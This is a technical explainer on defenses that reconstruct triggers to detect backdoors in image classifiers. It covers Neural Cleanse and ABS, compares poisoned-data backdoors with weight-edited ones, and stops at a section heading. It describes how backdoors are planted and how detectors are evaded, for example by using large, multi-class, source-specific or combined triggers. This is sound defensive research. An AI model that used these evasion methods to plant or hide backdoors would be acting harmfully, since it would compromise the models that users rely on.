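# Trigger-reconstruction defenses against neural backdoors: hand-edited weights compared with poisoned training data

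## What a backdoor is, and two ways to put one in a network

A backdoor, or Trojan, in a neural network is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network otherwise works as its users expect. When the trigger is present, a face recognizer may report the same person for every face, or a traffic-sign reader may mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a ready-made network. Backdoors are a concern for these users because nobody can tell what the network's millions of numbers do just by looking at them.

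Trigger-reconstruction defenses, also called "trigger inversion", examine such a finished network. They search for a small change to the input that pushes the network's predictions into one class, on the theory that an unusually easy way into a class may be a backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research program on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions. Most of the backdoors in such tests were introduced through tampered training data. An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the weights of a trained network, and it is much less clear how well the searches find backdoors made this way.

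### Weights, class scores and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A gray 28×28 picture of a handwritten digit, for instance, is 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants known as biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

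aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ stands for the outputs, or activations, of the neurons in layer i. Only the weights and biases differ between a trained network and an untrained one with the same layout.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, so anything that adds enough to one class's logit makes the network predict that class.

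The loss is a measure of error that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss is how much the loss would change, for each weight, if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Trigger reconstruction depends on applying the same calculus to the input, which means holding the weights fixed and computing how a class's logit would respond to a slight change in each pixel.

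### Two requirements, and a near relative

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers, describes roughly two requirements that a backdoored network must meet at once. It must be accurate enough on ordinary images for the user to accept it, and it must give the attacker's chosen answer on images with the trigger. The usual measure of the second requirement is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Neither this rate nor accuracy on ordinary images means much alone. For example, a network that answers "bird" to everything has a perfect attack success rate for "bird" but is too inaccurate for anyone to deploy.

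Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor in digit recognition, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network trained on unpoisoned data, so a user who checks accuracy on clean test images would find nothing wrong.

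Those backdoors affected one digit at a time. Trigger-reconstruction defenses mostly look for a broader kind. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the best-known of these defenses, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that sends arbitrary inputs, whatever their true class, to the same target class.

Adversarial examples also make a network misclassify altered images, but they exploit a weakness that an honestly trained network already has. The attacker computes a change to the input, usually one tailored to a single image, without modifying the network. A backdoor requires someone to alter the network or its training beforehand. The attacker can then choose almost any trigger, and the same trigger works on many images.

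That distinction is less clear in a network's behavior than in its history. The definition of a backdoor refers partly to how the network came to be that way, but a detector has only the network itself to examine. Researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool an untampered network on many different images. As Reese and colleagues point out, a detector that finds a patch with a strong effect on the predictions may have found either a backdoor or one of these perturbations. They report that false positives were a major problem throughout the IARPA program, even though its test team tried to make its models reasonably robust to adversarial examples so that the planted triggers would differ more from the accidental ones.

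### What a trigger does to a pixel

For patch triggers, which replace a small, fixed group of pixels, there is a standard formula. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

where x is the clean image, Δ the trigger pattern and x' the triggered image. The mask m has one entry for each pixel and says how strongly the pattern replaces what was there.

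For example, a pixel might have a clean value of 40 on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), while the pattern has 255 at that spot. If m = 1, the new value is 0 × 40 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the pattern replaces the pixel. If m = 0, the pixel stays at 40. If m = 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 255 = 83, which is still dark but lighter than before. Hong and colleagues allow only 0 and 1 in the mask. Wang and colleagues also allow values in between, because a gradient search needs values it can change in small steps. In a color image, they apply the same mask value to a pixel's red, green and blue channels.

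A white 4×4 square on a 32×32 image has a mask with 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008. The sum of the entries, 16, is a simple measure of the trigger's size. If m is instead 0.2 everywhere and Δ is a whole second picture, the formula produces a faint overlay across the entire image, and the mask sums to about 205. This is a non-patch trigger, one that spreads over much or all of the input. Other non-patch triggers, such as slight warps and many color filters, do not fit the formula with any fixed m and Δ, because their effect on a pixel depends on the image.

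### Through the training data

Gu and colleagues installed their backdoors by poisoning the training set. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The attacker doesn't have to choose which weights will carry the backdoor, because training lowers the loss on all the examples, and recognizing the trigger is one way to lower it.

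Gu and colleagues explain why the attack should be possible by picturing a backdoored network as two networks, one that does the ordinary job and a small one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the layout, so both jobs have to fit into the same set of weights. In the digit networks, they found that some filters in the first layer had specialized in detecting the trigger.

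Their better-known experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three resulting networks misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

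### Into the finished weights

The threat model in BadNets already allowed the attacker to set the network's parameters by hand, but Gu and colleagues mostly left that option unused. Hong and colleagues took it up, arguing that poisoning is only one way to install a backdoor. Their attacker starts with a working network and changes some of its weights so that the trigger sets off a chain of activations that ends in a high logit for the target class. They call these backdoors "handcrafted"; this report calls them "hand-edited". The attacker needs a few sample images to measure the effect of the changes, and the network never trains on poisoned data.

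Poisoning requires access to the training data or the training process, while direct editing requires only the finished model and some way to distribute the altered copy. When the data is poisoned, training determines where in the network the backdoor sits, as a by-product of lowering the loss. An attacker who edits the weights chooses the location, and can in principle do so with a particular defense in mind. This difference is the main reason to suspect that a defense that works on one kind of backdoor might fail on the other, though so far that is only a suspicion.

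Several published attacks fall between the two. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack for the common situation in which a company releases a model but not its training data. The attack uses the model to synthesize stand-in inputs for each class, then retrains part of the model on these inputs, with and without the trigger. The stand-ins need not look like the people or objects they replace. Across five applications, the altered models gave the attacker's answer on about 97% of original inputs with the trigger added and made, on average, 2.35% more errors on normal inputs. The attack starts with a finished model, as an edit does, but it is closer to poisoning because the backdoor comes from training on triggered, mislabeled examples.

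Other attackers let an optimizer pick the weight changes. Hong and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues (2020), who looked for small changes to a model's parameters, and Rakin and colleagues (2020), who looked for a few parameters to change by a lot. Classifying this work is partly a matter of taste. Hong and colleagues group it with poisoning because it optimizes for clean accuracy and the backdoor together, much as poisoned training does. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) groups gradient-guided weight changes with its own direct edits, because the attacker acts on a finished model.

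Their own attack also combines training with weight editing. They train a very narrow network on triggered images to respond to the trigger, then write its weights over a thin slice of the victim model, which never trains on a triggered image itself. BadNets includes a hybrid too. Gu and colleagues found neurons in a poisoned sign reader that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them. In the network retrained on Swedish signs, a factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered images from 62% to 45%, and on clean images from 75% to 68%.

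### Route and trigger are separate choices

The installation route doesn't determine what the trigger looks like. Attackers have used both small patches and whole-image effects, whether they poisoned the training data or edited the finished weights. (This comparison excludes a third route, changing the network's architecture, which can be found by inspecting the network's definition.) The table gives one published example of each combination. The poisoned, non-patch example is a 2017 attack by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, whose Hello Kitty picture Qi and colleagues later reused for their edited models.

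| Installation route | Patch trigger | Non-patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Gu and colleagues: a yellow square on a stop sign | Chen and colleagues: a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image |
| Direct editing of a trained model | Hong and colleagues: a 4×4-pixel square in the corner | Qi and colleagues: the same Hello Kitty picture, blended in at 20% strength |

Qi and colleagues also compared different triggers along the bottom row, where the route stays the same. They edited several backdoors into the same ImageNet classifier, which originally had 73.4% accuracy. A patch trigger reached a 99.9% attack success rate and left accuracy at 72.6%. The blended picture reached 99.2% and left accuracy at 72.5%. A color filter was harder to use as a trigger, reaching 92% success and lowering accuracy by about ten points. The patch and the blended picture worked about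 equally well for the attacker, but a defender who searches for small patches may find the patch much easier to detect.

A fair test of the installation route therefore has to hold the trigger fixed. Suppose a defense finds a yellow square installed by poisoning but misses a Hello Kitty overlay installed by editing. Either the edit or the overlay may have caused the miss, and we cannot tell which from the result. A fair test compares entries within a column of the table, where the same trigger is installed once by poisoning and once by editing, with similar attack success and clean accuracy. The best-known test of hand-edited backdoors against Neural Cleanse changed the installation route but also made the trigger larger.

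Holding the trigger fixed is difficult because some installation methods change it. Liu and colleagues chose only the outline of their trigger and computed its pixel values to activate particular neurons in the model. Hong and colleagues also tuned the pattern to the network in some of their experiments. Two triggers both called "checkerboard" may therefore have different pixels.

### What the defender has to work with

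Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained model, a set of correctly labeled clean images, and enough computing power to run tests. The defender does not know whether there is a backdoor or, if there is, what the trigger looks like, where it goes, or which class it targets. The method does not require the model's training data. Wang and colleagues ran the search on training images in their own experiments, but they report that test images worked about as well. The IARPA program made much the same assumptions because organizations that buy or download models often know little or nothing about how the models were trained.

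Some other defenses look for suspicious examples in the training set. This defender can't use them, and they wouldn't detect a direct edit anyway, because the victim's training set contains no poisoned examples. Inspecting the finished model and screening inputs while it is in use both make sense for either route. Qi and colleagues found that some input filters may work against their edited backdoors when the trigger is a fixed patch, but much less well when the trigger is more complex. Input filters act only once the model is running, so a defender who wants to know beforehand whether to trust the model has to examine the model itself.

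Trying every possible trigger is infeasible because a grayscale 4×4 patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256¹⁶ forms, about 3 × 10³⁸, even at a fixed position in the image. But the defender has the weights and can use them to compute the gradient of every class score with respect to every pixel. A search can start from clean images and follow these gradients toward a trigger.

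## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest patch that flips every input

A large enough change will push any image into any class, even in a network without a backdoor. For example, such a network will misclassify a stop sign if someone pastes a picture of a speed-limit sign over it. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Neural Cleanse to search, for each class, for the smallest change that sends every input to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method reports it as the likely target of a backdoor.

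### The shortcut

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. In a clean network, a single change that moves every image into class A has to be large, since it must work even for images that look nothing like A. A backdoor adds what Wang and colleagues call a shortcut, which lets a small step in the trigger's direction move any image into A.

Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs to class t, and |T| the size of a trigger whose target is t. Slightly simplified, their claim is

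δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

The first half follows almost from logic alone, because the trigger is itself a change that sends all inputs to t. The smallest such change therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, but it can be smaller, so the search may find a pattern the attacker never used.

The second half (≪ means "is much smaller than") is an empirical claim that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice, and that no comparably small change flips every input to a class that has no backdoor. Most of the method's successes and failures depend on this half.

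### The search for one class

For a suspected target class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimize

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The inner expression is the patch formula, and f is the network. The loss ℓ is low when the network gives class t a high probability on the altered images. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is just the sum of its entries, and λ sets how heavily size counts against success. The search uses the same mask and pattern for all the images, so a change that works on only one of them does little to lower the loss.

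The choice of λ can change which trigger has the lowest total loss. Suppose one candidate trigger has a mask size of 200 and gives the target class a probability of 99.9%, while another has a size of 16 and gives it 97%. Their classification losses are about 0.001 and 0.030. With λ = 0.001, adding λ times the mask size gives totals of 0.201 and 0.046, so the small trigger has the lower total. With λ = 0.00001, the totals are 0.003 and 0.031, so the large one does.

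No single λ suits every network, so the search adjusts it as it runs. The search code released with the paper, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at zero so that the search can first find a trigger that works, whatever its size. Once at least 99% of the altered images have landed in the target class for 10 steps in a row, the code switches on the size penalty. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after every 10 consecutive steps at or above 99%, and divides it by about 1.84 after every 10 consecutive steps below 99%. The mask shrinks until the trigger starts to fail, then grows a little and shrinks again. The code keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%.

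The objective penalizes only the mask, so the pattern can take any colors without penalty. It also doesn't require the result to look like a patch. On a 32×32 image, a mask of 0.02 at every pixel has a size of about 20, slightly more than the 16 of a solid 4×4 square, and shifts each pixel by at most 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The L1 penalty tends to push most mask entries toward zero, but a faint change to the whole image is also a valid solution if it flips the predictions.

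Other implementations don't always follow the original settings. trojanvision's *model_inspection*, part of a separate library of attacks and defenses, has the same multiplier, waiting period and 99% threshold. But *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained vision encoders, describes a Neural Cleanse test with λ fixed at 0.02 and 300 steps per class. The test also penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring mask pixels and stops early once the network's average confidence in the target class reaches 99%. Stopping there may leave a mask larger than necessary. With λ fixed, the masks for two classes may also correspond to different success rates, which makes their sizes harder to compare. When a paper reports that a backdoor evaded Neural Cleanse, it helps to check which version of the search it used.

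### From mask sizes to an alarm

A network with 43 classes yields 43 masks, and the method has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the median of the mask sizes, compute how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. Unlike an average, a median barely moves when one value is extreme, so a single backdoored class has little effect on the standard for judging it. The anomaly index of a class is

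|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks because they mean only that a class is hard to reach.

The released code includes a backdoored traffic-sign network and the output of a run on it. The median mask size was 64.47, and the mask for class 33 was 16.12, which is 48.35 below the median. The output lists a deviation of 13.24 and an anomaly index of 3.65, which equals 48.35 / 13.24. Since the definition includes a factor of 1.4826, the printed deviation must already include it, and the raw MAD is about 8.93. Scaling 13.24 again would wrongly give an index of 2.46. In this network, the method would flag any class with a mask smaller than about 38, and class 33 was the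 only one.

The threshold of 2 is better treated as a rule of thumb, to be judged by how well it separates real clean networks from backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which doesn't follow. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. A clean network with 43 classes would then have about one such class on average, and the method looks at the smallest mask of all. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models tested.

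### Six backdoored networks

In the original evaluation, Neural Cleanse completely separated backdoored networks from clean ones. Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of four networks, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The square covered roughly 1% of the image, except in the digit network, where a 4×4 square covered about 2%. They also tested two face recognizers from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning attack, which retrains a finished model on synthesized inputs. Trojan Square used a square trigger, and Trojan Watermark used one made of text and a symbol. Each covered about 7% of the image. All six backdoors had attack success rates of at least 97%.

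The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean counterpart. The table compares the size of each attacker's trigger with that of the mask the search found for the target class.

| Network | Classes | Attacker's trigger (pixels) | Reconstructed mask size | Other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
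| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

The 23 extra classes flagged in the YouTube network are about what chance would produce. If its 1,282 clean classes had normally distributed mask sizes, around 29 would fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues regard these false flags as harmless, because the classes are easier to reach than the rest and the repair method they propose barely affects accuracy. That is reasonable if the user already knows that the network has a backdoor, but false flags are a more serious problem for a user who is trying to find out. Neural Cleanse raised no alarms on the clean networks, but there were only five of them, since the two Trojan models started from the same original, and that is too few to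 estimate a false-alarm rate.

In the four poisoned networks, the search found patterns that roughly resembled the attacker's square and appeared in the same place, but with some pixels missing and some colors wrong. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. Training may not teach the network the trigger's exact shape and color, and the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. The reconstructed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, slightly better than the originals.

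In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed triggers differed from the attackers' triggers in location and appearance, and were about 11 and 6 times smaller. The researchers then compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to each trigger. In the poisoned networks, 58% to 89% of the neurons in either group were in both, compared with 10% and 12% in the Trojan models.

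Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's focus on particular neurons. They think that pushing those neurons hard also affects others, so a wider range of patterns activates the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns, which makes the attacker's own trigger harder to recover. This is early evidence that the way an attacker installs a backdoor can affect what a search finds. But the Trojan triggers were also much larger than most of the white squares, and the attackers had computed their pixel values to excite chosen neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the installation method.

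Running a separate search for every class is slow. On the graphics card that Wang and colleagues used, the YouTube network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and they estimate that a full analysis of more complex models, such as the Trojan ones, could take up to 17 days. They noticed that the classes with the smallest masks usually emerge within the first few steps, so a faster version stops all the searches early and finishes only the 100 most promising, plus another 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the YouTube network to 1.3 hours and barely changed the index, from 3.91 to 3.92.

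### The small-trigger assumption

The size penalty in the objective makes sense only if some change activates the backdoor and is much smaller than any that would flip a clean network's predictions. The search looks for the smallest change that works, which may be much smaller than the attacker's trigger. For example, the Trojan Square trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but a mask of size 311 also activated the backdoor.

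Wang and colleagues tested where the assumption fails by enlarging the white square in the traffic-sign network from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed masks grew too. Beyond 14×14, the target class was no easier to reach than the others by this measure, and its index fell below 2. A 14×14 square has 196 pixels, far above the cutoff of about 38 in the worked example. If the other classes had similar mask sizes in these networks, the search must have found much smaller substitutes for most of the large squares it detected.

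The largest trigger Neural Cleanse could detect covered 18% of the image in the digit network and 39% in the YouTube network. The paper attributes the difference to the number of classes: with more classes, a clean class takes a larger change to reach, so a larger trigger can still stand out. That can't be the only factor, because the limit for traffic signs was 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, which is barely above the limit for digits even though there are 43 sign classes and only 10 digit classes.

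A trigger can also have a large L1 norm and still be hard to see. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a paper on data poisoning, gives the example of backdoors whose triggers look like natural reflections. These triggers change many pixels in a way that people hardly notice. Because this makes the norm large, the backdoor can escape detection even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly.

Source-specific backdoors violate the assumption in another way. A trigger that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs may be tiny, but it doesn't flip every input. The standard search must also flip the yield signs, which the backdoor doesn't help with. The researchers propose searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. They tested this on one digit network with one such backdoor and found it. The number of searches grows quickly, from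 43 to 1,806 for the traffic signs. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation but leave the details to future work.

### The search assumption

The inequality is about the smallest change that exists, but the algorithm compares the smallest changes it finds, which may be larger. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it may not reach the shortcut from ordinary images. If it gets stuck, the target class gets a large mask and looks clean.

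Wang and colleagues suspected that complicated patterns might cause this. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly colored pixels in all four poisoned networks, and also tried triangles and checkerboards on the traffic signs. The method detected every backdoor. But these backdoors were all trained in the usual way, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on a network that someone had set up to give misleading gradients.

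They also gave the traffic-sign network nine 4×4 triggers for the same target class, in the corners, at the edges and in the center. One run of the search found only one of them, which is enough for detection because a single small trigger exposes the class. To remove the backdoor, the researchers retrained the network to ignore the trigger they had found, then searched again. After three rounds, all nine triggers had success rates below 5%.

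The code's 99% threshold is another weakness. If no mask reaches it, Wang's code saves the last one anyway, and its size is compared with the rest. λ may never have risen above zero in that case, so the objective may never have penalized the mask's size. A backdoor that works on 92% of images, for example, could in principle escape detection this way, unless the search found a variant that worked better than the attacker's trigger. This was a minor concern in the original experiments, because Wang and colleagues found that the choice of threshold made little difference to detection.

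### The outlier assumption

The final comparison assumes that classes without a backdoor have no comparably small triggers, so that the target class stands out. An attacker can make it stand out less by adding backdoors to more classes. When Wang and colleagues gave several traffic-sign classes their own triggers, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one. The limits were 3 of 10 classes for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube.

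The search still found the correct trigger for every backdoored class in these networks, and all of those triggers were smaller than the masks for clean classes. But there were too many small masks for them to count as outliers. They lowered the median and increased the typical deviation from it, which lowered every backdoored class's index. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the reconstructed triggers directly. In a network with only two classes, the comparison can never flag either class, because both masks are equally far from the median and so have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever their sizes.

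Clean classes can break the assumption too. *Pick your Poison* shows a trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for an unpoisoned class, and it worked almost perfectly. The paper connects this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are found by minimizing the same loss. Neural Cleanse therefore has to rely on a trigger's size relative to the others, not on its success rate. If a clean class has a natural trigger, meaning a small pattern that flips an untampered network's predictions, Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm. If many classes have one, a real backdoor may no longer stand out.

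None of these three assumptions involves poisoned data. Wang and colleagues explicitly include backdoors added after training among the attacks they want to detect, and the first half of their inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs, however the backdoor was installed. The installation method therefore affects Neural Cleanse only by changing how small the easiest trigger is, whether gradients lead to it, and how it compares with the triggers for other classes.

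## ABS and K-Arm: searching from suspect neurons and suspect classes

The pattern Neural Cleanse finds can depend on where its search starts. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran it on a network with a backdoor that made the network classify any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. For the airplane class, the search found something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time. Otherwise it found a pattern that probably represents a wing, a natural feature of airplanes. Such a pattern may be no smaller than the patterns for other classes, in which case Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor.

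Two later methods search more selectively. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) identifies neurons that might carry a backdoor, then searches for a trigger that activates them. K-Arm still searches class by class but spends more time on the classes where the search is going well. Both methods add assumptions, and one step in K-Arm relies on a side effect of poisoned training.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

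ABS takes its name from electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to part of a brain and observe the effect. The artificial version first runs the network on a clean image and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and computes how each class score responds. This gives one curve per class, which Liu and colleagues call a neuron stimulation function.

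The ABS paper gives the example of a neuron whose activation is 20 on an ordinary image and 70 on an image with the trigger. As ABS raises the activation from 20, the score for "car" peaks sharply near 70, reaching 1.2 instead of 0.1. ABS can find this peak without knowing the trigger because it sets the neuron's activation to 70 directly.

Liu and colleagues argue that a single neuron can have so much influence because training on poisoned data teaches the network to treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target class. One neuron or a small group most likely represents that feature. They also argue that the peak should appear whatever image ABS starts from, since the trigger has to work on every image. ABS therefore needs only one clean image per class.

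The argument about starting images applies to any backdoor that works on all inputs, but the argument about neurons applies only to backdoors trained from poisoned data, because an attacker who edits weights chooses how many neurons to use. A simple edit might use very few, which would help ABS, but the argument about neurons doesn't imply that it will.

ABS samples points on the curves rather than computing them exactly. In networks whose neurons set negative values to zero, the curves consist of straight segments and could be computed exactly, but the number of segments can grow as Nᵏ for k layers of N neurons, and the exact version took hours on a large network. Wherever three neighboring sample points are clearly not on a line, ABS takes more samples between them. It also staggers the sample points for different classes, so that if it misses a narrow peak in one curve, a bend in another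 may reveal it.

### From suspect neurons to a trigger

ABS ranks neurons by measuring how far each one can raise each class score above its ordinary value. It measures this on every available image from the other classes and keeps the smallest rise for each class, which removes neurons that raise the score only on some images. A neuron's rank depends on the gap between its largest and second-largest rises across the classes.

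Suppose one neuron raises the score for "cat" by at least 9 on every image and the score for "dog" by at least 8. Another neuron raises "cat" by at least 5 and the next most affected class by at least 1. The gaps are 1 and 4, so ABS ranks the second neuron higher even though it has a smaller effect on "cat". The first neuron probably represents something that cats and dogs share, such as fur. ABS keeps the 10 highest-ranked neurons.

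A neuron with a high peak in its curve may still be uncompromised, because the peak may lie at an activation that no image can produce. In one backdoored digit network, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a compromised one with similar curves. The highest activation that any image produced in the ordinary neuron was 1.8, too low to have an effect, while a triggered image produced an activation of 10.4 in the compromised neuron.

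ABS therefore has to find an input change that activates the suspect neuron. It uses gradient descent on a mask and a pattern to minimize

w₁ × (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ × (suspect neuron's activation) + w₃ × (mask size)

with a steep extra penalty if the mask exceeds a preset limit. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between the three aims. Ordinary neurons are hard to move alone, according to Liu and colleagues, because several of them respond to the same parts of an image. They expect a compromised neuron to be more independent.

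This objective doesn't include the target class's score. ABS checks the classification afterwards, by using 30% of the clean images to reconstruct the trigger and stamping it on the rest. ABS reports a backdoor if the trigger sends an unusually large share of those images to one class, compared with triggers built from 100 randomly chosen neurons. According to the code page that Liu maintains, the version entered in the IARPA competition also pushes up the target class's logit during its search, so results for "ABS" don't always refer to the same program.

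### How well ABS worked

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, far more than earlier studies had used. They made 170 of the backdoored networks themselves by poisoning training data, using nine triggers, including solid shapes, faint perturbations and two photo filters. Most of the pixel triggers covered about 6% of the image.

The table compares ABS with Neural Cleanse on the object-recognition and traffic-sign networks that they trained. Each range covers several network designs.

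| Networks and triggers | ABS: success rate of reconstructed triggers | Neural Cleanse: backdoors detected, one image per class | Neural Cleanse: backdoors detected, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10), pixel triggers | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), filters | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), pixel triggers | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), filters | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

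Liu and colleagues call all of these figures detection rates, but only the Neural Cleanse columns give the share of backdoored networks in which the method flagged the right class. The ABS column gives the average share of clean images that the reconstructed triggers misdirected, so a figure of 98% does not mean that ABS caught 98% of the networks.

ABS also builds triggers for clean networks. On traffic signs, the most effective one worked on 65% of images, well below the rates for backdoored networks. The gap was smaller for object recognition. In two of the four network designs, the highest rate for a clean network was 80%, while some groups of backdoored networks averaged 90%. Liu and colleagues say that only 2 of 20 clean networks reached 80% and that most were below 65%. The strongest false triggers were natural ones that looked like deer antlers. Most deer in the training pictures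 have antlers, so the networks learned to treat antlers as near-proof of a deer.

The choice of trigger size also favored ABS. In a separate object-recognition test, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with 6% triggers, and none with larger ones. Wang and colleagues had found a much higher limit, about 19%, for traffic signs. Strong natural features such as antlers may explain part of the difference, because clean classes with such features also have small triggers. With triggers of 4% or less, the two methods might have performed about equally well in the comparison.

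ABS has its own limit on trigger size, which the defender sets. ABS works regardless of trigger size only if this limit is high enough, though *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, lists independence from trigger size as one of the method's advantages. When the limit was at least as large as the real trigger, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 85% of images. With the usual limit of 6%, the rate fell to 40% for triggers that covered a quarter of the image. Raising the limit would probably cause more false alarms, because larger natural triggers would then qualify, but Liu and colleagues give no figures for clean networks at higher limits.

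ABS was usually faster than Neural Cleanse. With one image per class, it took between 4 and 26 minutes on the traffic-sign networks, while Neural Cleanse took between 21 minutes and 14 hours. On a face recognizer with 2,622 classes, ABS took about 5 hours, and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. The difference was small on the deepest 10-class network, where ABS took 21 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 23.

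### Filters as triggers

Two of the nine triggers were Instagram filters. "Nashville" makes a photo yellowish and increases its contrast, and "Gotham" turns it black and white with a bluish tint. Liu and colleagues call these feature-space attacks because the triggered images share features in the network's internal activations rather than particular pixels.

ABS can keep its first stage unchanged, since stimulating a neuron requires no guess about the trigger's form. For the reconstruction, it replaces the patch with a formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the maximum, minimum and average of the surrounding pixels. The search adjusts the formula's coefficients, with an extra term that favors similarity to the original image. The reconstructed filters worked on 90% to 100% of images. Both filters are simple enough for a single layer of this kind to imitate, and Liu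 and colleagues leave more complex transformations to future work.

### When one neuron isn't enough

ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. This was true of all the networks Liu and colleagues studied. They found an average of 2 to 8 compromised neurons per network, depending on the design, and could reconstruct a working trigger from any one of them.

They also tried to break the assumption by training networks to spread the backdoor out. One version penalized differences in activation within a layer, and two others penalized differences between a layer's response to clean and triggered images. They increased the penalties until accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 points. ABS still detected all of these networks, but only when it followed up 40 neurons instead of 10.

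*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a more successful attack, in which a network is trained to misbehave only when a yellow triangle and a red square appear together. This backdoor requires several neurons to be active at once, and it easily evaded ABS. Liu and colleagues had excluded combined triggers from their threat model, but the attack used ordinary poisoning, so poisoned training doesn't guarantee that a single neuron will reveal the backdoor. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also warns that more advanced attacks may hide or override the link between one neuron and the backdoor.

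Backdoors that affect only one source class were another difficulty, because a trigger that has to fool only one class of images is much easier to find by accident. ABS found 9 out of 10 such backdoors in an object-recognition test, using five extra images per class. But in a clean network, it also found a trigger for "deer" that worked every time and again resembled antlers.

### Which weight attacks ABS faced

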